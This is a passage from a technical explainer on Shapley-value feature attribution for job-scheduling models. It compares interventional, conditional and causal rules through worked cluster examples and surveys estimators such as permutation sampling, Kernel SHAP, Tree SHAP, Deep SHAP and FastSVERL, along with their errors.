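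### Two rules for the unknown features

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the case being explained and $S$ the set of known features. $X$ is a case drawn at random from the reference, and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. The coalition value in interventional attribution is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

and in conditional attribution it is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

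The interventional rule overwrites the features in $S$ with the values from $x$ in each reference case, then averages the model's outputs. The conditional rule averages the outputs over only the reference cases that already match $x$ on the features in $S$. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree in general only when the features are independent.

Interventional attribution is also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional attribution is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of feature combinations that occur in the data.

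Interventional attribution normally takes all the unknown features from the same reference case, which preserves the relations among them and breaks only their relations with the known features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a cruder variant that draws each unknown feature separately. This can change even the starting point of the explanation. In an example from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), two flags are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. Its average output is 0.5. If the flags are drawn separately, the average drops to 0.25, so the attributions for a case with both flags at 1 sum to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

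### Three models that always agree

A cluster has 100 processor units. O is the number occupied and F the number free, so O + F is always 100. A model produces a load score, and the scheduler holds back new jobs when the score is high. Here are three possible models:

- O/100
- 1 − F/100
- the average of the two

All three give the same score in every state the cluster can be in. With 90 units occupied and 10 free, they output 0.9. In the reference state, with 50 occupied and 50 free, they output 0.5, so the difference to explain is 0.4.

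Interventional attribution requires the following outputs:

| Known features | Input to the model | O/100 | 1 − F/100 | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none | O = 50, F = 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| O | O = 90, F = 50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| F | O = 50, F = 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| both | O = 90, F = 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Conditional attribution needs a collection of states because a single reference with 50 units occupied contains no case where O is 90. Suppose the cluster's past states cover the whole range and average 50 units occupied. Every past state with O = 90 has F = 10, so knowing either feature alone brings the output of all three models to 0.9. Whichever feature becomes known first receives the whole 0.4 and the other receives nothing, so each receives 0.2 when averaged over the two orders.

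| Model | Interventional (O, F) | Conditional (O, F) |
|---|---|---|
| O/100 | (0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| 1 − F/100 | (0, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Average of the two | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |

Using the past states as the reference would not change the interventional column, because the models are linear and only the averages of O and F matter.

The two middle rows of the first table describe impossible clusters, one with 140 units and the other with 60. A model could not have learned from training data what to output for them, yet the interventional attributions depend on those outputs.

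Conditional attribution avoids unrealistic feature combinations, but it assigns half the rise in the first model to free capacity (F), which that model never reads. An engineer deciding whether to repair a broken free-capacity feed can't tell from these attributions whether the running model needs the feed, because they are identical for both models and only the second needs it.

### Crediting only what the model reads

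Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional rule on causal grounds. They argue that we should measure an input's effect on a model's output by setting that input and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged. Observing that a feature has some value also tells us about related features, whereas setting it to that value does not change them.

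This argument requires knowing only that the model's inputs determine its output, not what causes what in the outside world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the model. The real cluster cannot have 90 occupied units and 50 free ones, but anyone can enter both numbers into the model and read off the result.

Conditional attribution can credit a feature the model does not read without breaking the Shapley axioms. One of these axioms gives zero credit to a player that never changes the value of a coalition. In the cluster example, F does change coalition values because knowing F reveals O, so F can receive credit under the axiom even though the model does not read it. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore use a separate condition, which they call Dummy, that requires zero credit for any feature the model does not reference.

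Conditional attribution can give credit to features that a model does not use, and this happens in ordinary data too. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of them, but the other seven also received non-zero attributions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a linear example in which an unused feature receives as much credit as a used one.

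A feature's conditional attribution can even fall when the feature changes in a way that raises the score. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, restated for scheduling, is a score that gives a job 100 points for high priority and 1 point for being small. Three kinds of job are equally common: small with high priority, large with high priority, and small with ordinary priority. For a high-priority job, the attribution for size is about −7.9 if the job is small and +16.1 if it is large. An owner would conclude that being small lowers the score, although it always adds a point. The attributions have these signs because every large job in the mix has high priority, so learning that a job is large raises its expected score.

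Rare values cause a further problem. Suppose a scheduler records waiting times to the second and memory requests to the byte, and every feature of a job has a value that no other job shares. Any one feature then identifies the job, so the first feature to become known receives the whole difference. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, regardless of how the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would produce this result. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but they found no clear way to decide how close the values must be, and the attributions depend on that choice.

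Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests, which are less persuasive than their argument. They took linear models with known coefficients and defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Interventional attributions came much closer to this standard than conditional ones. But for a linear model, that standard is the interventional attribution, so the tests were almost certain to favor it.

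### Keeping to states that can occur

The best-known test on the other side is circular in the same way. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP and treat the interventional calculation as an approximation to it. They warn that the approximation can be very wrong when features are related, even for a linear model. In simulations with three features, they measured accuracy against the conditional attribution and found the interventional calculation less accurate than each of their alternatives once the correlation passed 0.05.

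Estimating conditional attributions is difficult because the analyst needs to know how the unknown features are distributed given every possible subset of known ones. Aas and colleagues offer several methods. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, for which the conditional distributions have a formula. Another assumes no particular distribution and weights past cases by how closely they resemble the explained case on the known features. This worked well with up to about three known features, but larger subsets had too few close matches, so the researchers also tried using the normal distribution for those.

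Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a stronger case against the interventional rule. They observe that a model can be rewritten in many ways without changing its output on any case that can occur. In the cluster example, O + F − 100 is always zero, so we can add any multiple of it to the score. Adding one hundredth of it to the first model gives

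$$\frac{O}{100}+\frac{O+F-100}{100}=\frac{2O+F}{100}-1$$

This fourth model also outputs 0.9 in the busy state and 0.5 in the reference state. Its interventional attributions are +0.8 for O and −0.4 for F. Other multiples can give any pair of numbers that adds up to 0.4. The conditional attributions remain at 0.2 each.

Janzing and colleagues could answer that these models are different programs and should have different explanations, which is true for someone maintaining the software. But training doesn't favor one version over another, since all of them fit the data equally well. Frye and colleagues add that complex models, especially neural networks, can behave erratically on inputs unlike any in their training data, so testing them on impossible states is a poorly controlled experiment even on the program itself.

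Rewriting a model can also hide what it depends on. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict high incomes from census data, then adjusted it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The adjusted model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. Its interventional attribution for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but conditional attribution gave similar explanations for both models. An operator could likewise conceal that a scheduler favours one department by giving it project codes, which reveal the department, instead of the department itself.

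Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite conclusion about fairness, that conditional attribution may make a model appear to use a forbidden feature when it does not. The disagreement is about what "using" a feature means. Under the interventional rule, a model uses the department if the department is one of its inputs and changing that input changes the output. Under the conditional rule, the model uses the department if the output depends on information the department carries. A large conditional attribution for a feature the model does not read is therefore a reason to look for a proxy, but it does not show that the model was built to discriminate.

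Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for proxies by training a second model to predict a person's group from the attributions for their decision. If it predicts better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if it approves both at the same rate. Because the second model uses the attributions of all the features together, it could reveal a reliance on project codes even where the department's own attribution is zero. The test would also flag groups that differ in something the scheduler may legitimately consider, such as job size.

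In one experiment, Frye and colleagues compared interventional and conditional attribution using a standard of accuracy that didn't depend on either definition. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features that normally rise and fall together. In 1 per cent of the cases, the first five features broke the pattern. A model identified these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should have given its five largest attributions to those features. Interventional attribution failed for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional attribution failed far less often.

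The interventional rule did badly because it mixes feature values from different ordinary cases. The mixtures break the usual patterns, so the model correctly flags them as outliers. This result is relevant to a system that monitors a cluster for abnormal combinations of readings. It may not apply to a model that ranks jobs, because broken patterns matter most in outlier detection.

### True to the model or true to the data

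Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. Interventional attributions are true to the model because they describe what a particular program does with its inputs. Conditional attributions also reflect how those inputs vary together in the world, which makes them true to the data.

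A linear example shows how credit moves between related features. The model is $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the case has all three features equal to 1. Interventional attribution gives 1, 2 and 3. If the features are normally distributed and $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, while $x_1$ is unrelated to them, conditional attribution gives

$$\phi_1=1,\qquad \phi_2=2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

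If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.8, as a scheduler's queue length and waiting time might, they receive attributions of 2.4 and 2.6. Both attributions approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

Chen and colleagues tested the two rules on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set them to their average values one at a time, starting at the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They conclude that an applicant who wants to know what to change needs interventional attributions, and that most model explanations have this kind of purpose.

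The result follows largely from the design, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model removes exactly its interventional attribution. It also assumes that people can change one feature while holding the others fixed, which nobody can do on the cluster. Under the third model, which averages the two scores, O has an interventional attribution of 0.2. But if the operator freed 40 units, the load score would fall by 0.4, because F would rise as O fell.

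For the second task, finding causes, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did, because conditional attribution spread credit across related genes. They also found that a different training method could make the model spread its weight over related genes, which reduced the need for the attribution rule to spread the credit.

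For a scheduler, this suggests using interventional attribution to find a fault in the program or to decide which data feeds the program needs. Conditional attribution suits an analyst who wants to know which cluster conditions accompany high scores. A job owner's question can fit neither method exactly. "Was my job delayed because the cluster was full?" concerns the program's actual decision, but the owner does not care whether the program measured fullness by O or by F.

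*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) argues against making truth to the model the default, because explaining a model apart from the setting where people use it does not help in judging its effects on real populations. Chen and colleagues had already noted that conditional attribution can reveal when a model relies indirectly on an excluded feature, although they add that simpler correlation checks would also find this.

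Researchers still disagree about how to handle correlated features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools default to interventional attribution, and warns that this can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* raises a similar concern about impossible inputs. In its study, however, analysts rated the variant that treats every feature as independent the clearest, although it produces the most impossible inputs. Perceived clarity is therefore a poor guide to whether the calculation suits the data.

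### Causal attribution

Conditional attribution shares credit between related features without asking why they are related. Heskes, Sijben, Bucur and Claassen proposed causal Shapley values in 2020 to bring causal knowledge into the explanation. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes the causal rule as filling in unknown features according to what would happen if someone set the known ones. In the notation used above, the coalition value is

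$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

where "do" means setting the features in the world and letting the consequences follow. Janzing and colleagues use the same symbol for setting the inputs of a program, which has no consequences for the other inputs. That difference in meaning separates causal attribution from interventional attribution.

Suppose a cluster is busy half the time and quiet the other half. When it is busy, the queue is long and jobs wait 8 hours. When it is quiet, the queue is short and jobs wait 2 hours. One model outputs 1 if the wait is long and 0 otherwise, and a second outputs 1 if the queue is long and 0 otherwise. Both output 1 when the cluster is busy and 0.5 on average, so the difference to explain is 0.5. Assume that long queues cause long waits and that waits have no effect on queues.

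| Rule | Model reads the wait (queue, wait) | Model reads the queue (queue, wait) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Causal | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |

Unlike conditional attribution, causal attribution can distinguish between the two situations. In the first model, it gives the queue half the credit, because a long queue causes the long wait that the model uses as input. In the second model, it gives the wait no credit, because making one job wait longer would not lengthen the queue.

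The causal row changes if the assumption is wrong. Suppose a hardware failure had caused both the long queue and the long waits, and neither affected the other. Setting the queue length would then not change the waits, and causal attribution would match interventional attribution for both models. The records of queues and waits could look identical under either causal explanation, so the data alone would not be enough to choose between them.

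An analyst therefore needs to know which features affect which others and whether anything outside the model affects several of them at once, and needs enough data to estimate the size of these effects. A causal graph shows which of these effects exist by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) covers methods that assign credit to the arrows of such a graph.

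Some scheduling relations are easy to put in a causal graph. Job arrivals lengthen the queue, for example, and queue length is unlikely to affect arrivals unless users check it before submitting. For many other features, the operator would have to guess the causal relations. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states in its subtitle that multivariate feature importance "needs causal context", but an explanation built on a guessed graph depends on the guess being right.

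Causal attribution also helps little with O and F. The numbers of occupied and free units describe the same fact, so nobody can set one and observe its effect on the other. Occupied units therefore don't cause a shortage of free ones in the way that a queue causes a wait.

### Grouping, dropping and reporting

When features are related exactly, the simplest remedy is to group them. The analyst treats O and F as a single player called "occupancy", so that both are known or neither is. The calculation then never uses a cluster of 140 units. Occupancy receives 0.4 in all four models, under both the interventional and the conditional rule. The columns of a one-hot code also belong in one group, because adding them one at a time creates jobs with two classes or none.

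There are two ways to compute a group's share, and they can give different results. *groupShapley* (2021) computes Shapley values for groups of features, with each group joining the coalition as one player. Aas and colleagues instead compute attributions for individual features, then combine those of related features.

Suppose a job starts only if it has enough processors, enough memory and a valid reservation, and the reference job has none of them. Each condition receives 1/3, so adding the shares for processors and memory gives hardware 2/3. If hardware is a single player from the start, it receives 1/2, because hardware and reservation are then two players that contribute equally. Adding the shares afterwards also leaves any impossible combinations in the calculation, so grouping first is safer when features are exactly related.

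Grouping works less well when features are only loosely correlated. An analyst who merges queue length with waiting time can no longer tell which of them moved the score, and that may be what the owner wants to know. On a busy cluster, almost every reading rises with the load, so grouping all correlated features would leave a single group that receives the entire attribution. If separate groups are still correlated with one another, the analyst still has to choose between interventional and conditional attribution.

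Dropping a duplicate feature before training prevents the problem, because a model that receives only O cannot split its weight between O and F. The model loses no information. Designers can often do this easily, although at least one published job-admission model takes both used and free capacity as inputs. Dropping a feature does not help explain a decision already made, since the retrained model is not the one that refused the job. It is also unsuitable for features that overlap only partly, because each may contain information the other lacks. But if all the features are kept, retraining can shift weight between related ones and reverse their ranking.

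An explanation can also omit a feature the model does not use, without changing the model. This does not affect the interventional attributions of the remaining features, but it changes their conditional attributions. In the first cluster model, omitting F raises O's conditional attribution from 0.2 to 0.4. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in a model of mortality among 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, yet adding the index to a conditional explanation gave it credit and reduced the relative importance of the other features. A conditional explanation therefore needs to state which features it covers, including those the model does not use.

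An auditor can learn more from both attributions than from either alone. If the interventional result is (0.4, 0) and the conditional result is (0.2, 0.2), the program relies on O, and F carries much of the same information. If the interventional result is (0.8, −0.4), as for the fourth model, the large attributions with opposite signs on closely related features may result from the model's behaviour in impossible states. The comparison takes extra work because the conditional attributions need their own estimates. The R package shapr, which grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues, provides many of the methods. Someone whose job is still queuing would usually find a single attribution for occupancy easier to follow than two sets of numbers for O and F.

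The explanation should state which rule the analyst chose. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) does this in a few lines. It gives the formula for its interventional rule, states that the unknown features come from a background distribution, and names two alternatives, the conditional rule and a "path-dependent" rule that follows the structure of the trees in tree models. Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent rule's results resembled interventional attributions more than conditional ones, so it is not a substitute for the conditional rule.

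Stating the formula makes clear which rule an explanation uses, provided that the explanation also identifies the reference cases and any groups of features. The software's name is not enough, because its default may differ between versions. The word "interventional" is also ambiguous, because *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* uses it for the causal rule.

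## Computing the values and estimating their error

The two-job example needed eight coalition values, one for each subset of its three features. A scheduler with 14 features needs 16,384, and one with 33 needs about 8.6 billion. According to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), exact calculation takes at least $2^n$ operations for $n$ features.

The interventional rule also runs the model once per reference case for every coalition. Fourteen features form 16,384 coalitions, so explaining one decision with 100 reference jobs takes about 1.6 million runs. A fast model might do this in seconds, but a model that includes an optimiser could not. A theatre optimiser that takes 10 seconds to build a schedule would need almost two days, even with a single reference case.

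Analysts therefore usually estimate the attributions, or use a shortcut that works for one type of model.

### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling uses the definition of the Shapley value as an average over joining orders:

1. Start from the reference case and draw a random order of the features.
2. Switch the features to the explained case's values one at a time, in that order, and run the model after each switch.
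3. Credit each feature with the change in output at its own step.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each feature's credits.

The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any scheduler, including one that contains an optimiser. With 14 features and one reference case, 100 orderings of the features take 1,302 runs, or about 3.6 hours with the 10-second optimiser. The steps above follow the interventional rule. For conditional attribution, the analyst would also need a way to draw likely values for the unknown features.

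In the two-job example, job A's longer wait adds 9 points if it changes before the priority and 3 points if it changes afterwards. The two orders are equally likely, so the average is 6 points and the standard deviation is 3. The standard error after $m$ random orders is $3/\sqrt{m}$, so taking nine times as many orders cuts it to a third, for example from 0.3 after 100 orders to 0.1 after 900.

An analyst working on a real scheduler does not know the standard deviation in advance but can estimate it from the sampled contributions. About 95 per cent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true attribution. With 100 sampled orders, the estimate for waiting time would usually lie between 5.4 and 6.6.

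The error differs between features. The GPU request always contributes −4, so its estimate is exact after one order.

Running each order both forwards and backwards can reduce the error with little extra computation. If waiting time changes before priority in one order, it changes after priority in the reverse order, so the pair gives contributions of 9 and 3. Their average, 6, is exact here because the score has no interactions among three or more features.

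### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP also needs only the model's outputs, but it estimates all the attributions together by regression. Each coalition supplies one row of data, with a 1 for every known feature and a 0 for every unknown one. The regression fits a base value and one coefficient per feature to the coalition values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression covers all coalitions and weights the squared errors by

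$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of the same size as $S$. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions. This forces the base value to equal the reference output and the attributions to add up to the difference being explained. Among the other coalitions, the smallest and largest have the most weight. With 14 features, a coalition of one feature has 924 times the weight of a coalition of seven.

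With three features, each of the six partial coalitions has a weight of 1/3. Fitting the regression to the two-job table gives +6 for waiting time, −17 for priority and −4 for GPUs, which are the exact attributions. The fitted formula is still off by 3 points on four of the six partial coalition values, because a sum of separate feature effects cannot reproduce the interaction between waiting time and priority.

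Schedulers with many features have too many coalitions to evaluate, so Kernel SHAP samples them. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the estimates converge to the true attributions as the sample grows. If the features do not interact, a small sample gives exact attributions, provided it contains enough different coalitions.

A finite sample can introduce bias as well as random error. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports that attempts to remove the bias have generally made the estimates vary much more. Repeating the calculation with new samples can measure the random error but not the bias.

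Sampling each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features, also helps here. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They split the coalition values into an "even" part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an "odd" part, which has opposite signs for the two. The even part cancels out of the Shapley values. Paired sampling separates the two parts, so the even part no longer adds noise to the estimates.

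Fumagalli and colleagues used this result to design an estimator, OddSHAP, which also models the most important interactions. They compared it with permutation sampling and LeverageSHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP, allowing each estimator about 100 coalition values per feature. The table gives typical errors, calculated as the square roots of their mean squared errors, for four of their eight test problems.

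| Test problem | Features | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Estate | 15 | 0.073 | 0.018 | 0.0007 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Crime | 101 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

The errors are in the units of each model's output, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On these four problems, the regression's errors were roughly a quarter to a half of those from permutation sampling. OddSHAP's errors were smaller still, although another recent method, RegressionMSR, was more accurate than OddSHAP on two of the problems not shown here.

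Sampling can take longer than exact calculation when there are few features. In the master's thesis *From Kernel to Permutation Estimator*, Chen (2023) explained 200 decisions by a reinforcement-learning agent that bids for advertising space. With eight features and 800 reference cases, exact calculation took 1 hour 13 minutes, permutation sampling 4 hours 25 minutes and Kernel SHAP 7 hours 4 minutes.

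Chen also reports that, with four features, Kernel SHAP's attributions were on average only 85 per cent similar to the exact ones. Four features have 14 partial coalitions, and Kernel SHAP is exact if it evaluates all of them. The gap may therefore reflect different software settings or randomness in the bidding agent, so it is not a reliable measure of sampling error.

### Errors that a correct total hides

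A small reference sample adds its own error. Suppose half the past jobs on a cluster are like job B and half are like the typical job used earlier. An analyst draws 25 of them as the reference and happens to get 15 like B and 10 like the typical job.

| Reference | Average score | Waiting time | Priority | GPUs | Job A's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All past jobs | 6.5 | +4 | −8.5 | −5 | −3 |
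| Sample of 25 | 7.6 | +4.4 | −10.2 | −4.8 | −3 |

The values in both rows add up to job A's score, but the sample overstates the effect of priority by 1.7 points, which is an ordinary sampling error. Priority's attribution is −17 against a job like B and 0 against the typical job, so its standard deviation across past jobs is 8.5. The standard error is therefore 1.7 with 25 reference jobs and 0.85 with 100.

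Sampling more orders with the same 25 reference jobs would not reduce this error, but drawing a new reference job for every order would. The usual standard error would then cover both the choice of orders and the choice of reference jobs. For priority, that standard error would be about 0.88 after 100 orders.

In Chen's experiment, reducing the reference set from 800 cases to 80 cut Kernel SHAP's running time from about 7 hours to 43 minutes, but similarity to the exact attributions fell from 88 to 62 per cent. Grouping the 800 cases into 80 clusters instead took 56 minutes and gave 67 per cent similarity. Each figure comes from a single run, so clustering's slightly higher similarity could be due to chance.

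The total does not reveal errors from sampling orders either. Every order begins with the reference score and ends with the explained job's score, so its steps always add up to the difference between the two. A single order could credit waiting time with +9, priority with −20 and GPUs with −4. The total of −15 is right, but the first two attributions are each wrong by 3 points. Kernel SHAP constrains its regression to produce the correct total. Checking the sum can therefore reveal a programming mistake, but not whether the individual attributions are accurate.

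### Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP computes attributions for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees. It needs access to the trees themselves, including their splits and leaf values. The original algorithm's running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is on the order of 80,000 steps, whether the model has 14 features or 33.

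Tree SHAP has no error from sampling coalitions, but the analyst still has to choose how to fill in the unknown features. The background version fills them in from a set of reference cases and gives interventional attributions. Its running time rises with the number of reference cases, but a small set causes the error described above.

The path-dependent version needs no reference cases. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes, it takes the same branch as the explained case at every split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and takes a weighted average of their results. The weights come from the number of training cases that took each branch, according to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025).

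The result can depend on the order of the splits. Suppose a model outputs 1 for a job that is both small and high-priority, and 0 for any other job. Its training data contain ten jobs:

- 4 small jobs with high priority
- 1 large job with high priority
- 1 small job with ordinary priority
- 4 large jobs with ordinary priority

One tree tests priority and then size, and another tests them in the reverse order. Both trees give every job the same output. For a small, high-priority job, that output differs from the average by 0.6, and the attributions are as follows.

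| Method | Priority | Small size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Path-dependent, priority tested first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, size tested first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The path-dependent version is exact for its own coalition values, but those values depend on how the training software built the tree. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes this inconsistency and says that the path-dependent version is still the most widely used in practice because it is fast. For a dispute about one job, the background version is usually better because the analyst can choose and report the reference jobs.

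Rounding can also affect the results of an exact formula. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* reports that Linear TreeSHAP, a faster variant of Tree SHAP, is numerically unstable. No version of Tree SHAP covers a capacity check or an optimiser that acts on the trees' output, so an analyst who wants to include that step needs a sampling method.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP is a shortcut for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares a network's behaviour on the explained case with its behaviour on a reference case. The analyst needs access to the network's internal units and connections, because the method works backwards through them:

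1. Run the network on both cases and record how much each unit's input and output differ between them.
2. For each unit, divide the change in its output among its inputs, then divide each share by the change in that input. The result is a multiplier.
3. Starting from the network's output, multiply the multipliers along each path back to a feature and add up the paths.
4. Multiply each feature's total by the difference between its values in the two cases.

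The method replaces each nonlinear part of the network with a straight line between the reference case and the explained case. This takes roughly one forward and one backward pass for each reference case, so it is much faster than evaluating thousands of coalitions. However, Lundberg and Lee derive it by assuming that the features are independent and the network is linear.

Suppose part of a network adds the hours of queued work, $q$, to the hours of running work, $r$, and outputs any excess over one hour, $\max(0, q+r-1)$. The reference has $q=0$ and $r=0$, and the explained case has $q=2$ and $r=1$. The output rises by 2 while the sum of the inputs rises by 3, so Deep SHAP assigns 2/3 to each hour of input. This gives attributions of 1.33 for queued work and 0.67 for running work.

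The exact Shapley values are 1.5 for queued work and 0.5 for running work. Queued work alone would raise the output to 1, whereas running work alone would leave it at 0. Deep SHAP misses this difference because it never evaluates the two features separately. Its total is again correct, and repeating the calculation would give the same error. An analyst can estimate the error for a particular scheduler by comparing Deep SHAP with a long run of permutation sampling on a few dozen decisions, using the same reference cases.

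### Learning to predict attributions with FastSVERL

A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning may make thousands of decisions a day, and sampling has to estimate the attributions for each one separately. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train neural networks that can estimate the attributions for any state. Their method, FastSVERL, covers all three SVERL targets: behaviour, outcome and prediction.

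For behaviour, the first network learns the coalition values. It is trained to predict the probability of an action from a state with some of its features hidden. Many states can share the visible features, so the prediction that minimises squared error is the action's average probability across those states, which is the conditional coalition value.

A second network learns the attributions. For state $s$, action $a$ and coalition $S$, let $v_{s,a}(S)$ be the coalition value and $\hat\phi_i(s,a)$ the network's attribution for feature $i$. Training minimises

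$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{s,a}(S)-v_{s,a}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

FastSVERL trains its second network to solve the Kernel SHAP regression for all states together. The training loss is an average over the states that the policy visits, all actions with equal probability, and coalitions drawn in proportion to the Kernel SHAP weights. Once trained, the network produces a full set of attributions in one pass.

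Its attributions need not add up correctly, so FastSVERL divides the remaining difference equally among the $n$ features:

$$\phi_i\approx\hat\phi_i(s,a)+\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\pi(a\mid s)-v_{s,a}(\emptyset)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j(s,a)\Bigr)$$

Suppose the true attributions for three features are 0.20, 0.10 and 0, but the network predicts 0.14, 0.10 and 0. The correction adds 0.02 to each, giving 0.16, 0.12 and 0.02. The total is now right, but the second attribution is less accurate and the third feature gets credit for an influence it does not have. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the corrected attributions are exact if the network is flexible enough to represent the best possible solution and training reaches it, but in practice training may not reach it.

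#### Measured errors

Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL on grid problems and on Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code, but not on a scheduler. The smallest version of Mastermind has 8 features and 53 states, so they could calculate the exact attributions. For outcome explanations, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the coalition values and the attributions. Errors in the coalition values made the attributions less accurate.

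A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. That might be small for an expected return of several points, but it would be large for an action probability. An operator should therefore compare the error with the size of the attributions.

The largest game had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, far too many for an exact check. Training for behaviour explanations still converged, after about 1.2 million updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second. Beechey and Şimşek point out that convergence does not establish accuracy, because the second network may have learned to reproduce the first network's errors. For outcome explanations, the second network's final loss rose from 0.16 in the 24-feature game to 0.76 in the 36-feature game.

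They also tried leaving out the first network. When training needs a coalition value, this version picks one stored state that matches the known features and uses the action probability in that state. Individual values are noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates. For behaviour explanations in the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact coalition values.

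A scheduler's logs may not contain enough matching states for this to work, especially if they record features so precisely that few values repeat.

#### When the policy or the data change

If a scheduler keeps learning, attributions for last week's policy may be wrong for today's. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent and varied the number of network updates per policy update. With one or two, errors rose sharply when the agent was improving fastest, but with 10 or 50 they stayed relatively low. A scheduler that continues to learn in service therefore needs computing time set aside to keep its explanations current.

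Using data from an earlier policy poses another problem, because that policy may have visited different states. FastSVERL weights each record by the probability of its action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy started a job with probability 0.2 and the current one starts it with probability 0.6, the record gets a weight of 3.

In the smallest Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error, but new data from the current policy gave better results. In a small grid problem, raw weights were worse than no weights, and FastSVERL did best when it rescaled the weights to add up to one within each batch. Weighting also cannot make up for states missing from the data. If the old scheduler never let the queue grow beyond 20 jobs, its logs contain no information about how the new one behaves with 50.

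### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends mainly on what the analyst can access and how soon someone needs the explanation.

| Scheduler | Time available | Estimator | Error to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model with up to about 14 features | Seconds to minutes per decision | Exact calculation | Size of the reference sample |
| Tree model that scores jobs or forecasts durations | Less than a second | Tree SHAP with reference cases | Size of the reference sample |
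| Neural network that scores jobs | Less than a second | Deep SHAP | Difference from permutation sampling on some decisions |
| Model available only through its outputs | Minutes | Kernel SHAP with paired coalitions, or permutation sampling with reversed orders | Variation between repeated samples, and size of the reference sample |
| Forecast followed by an optimiser | Hours | Permutation sampling with the optimiser included | Standard error of each attribution |
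| Reinforcement-learning policy with many decisions to explain | Long training beforehand, then less than a second | FastSVERL | Difference from exact or sampled conditional attributions on some states |

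## Checking whether the explanation stays the same

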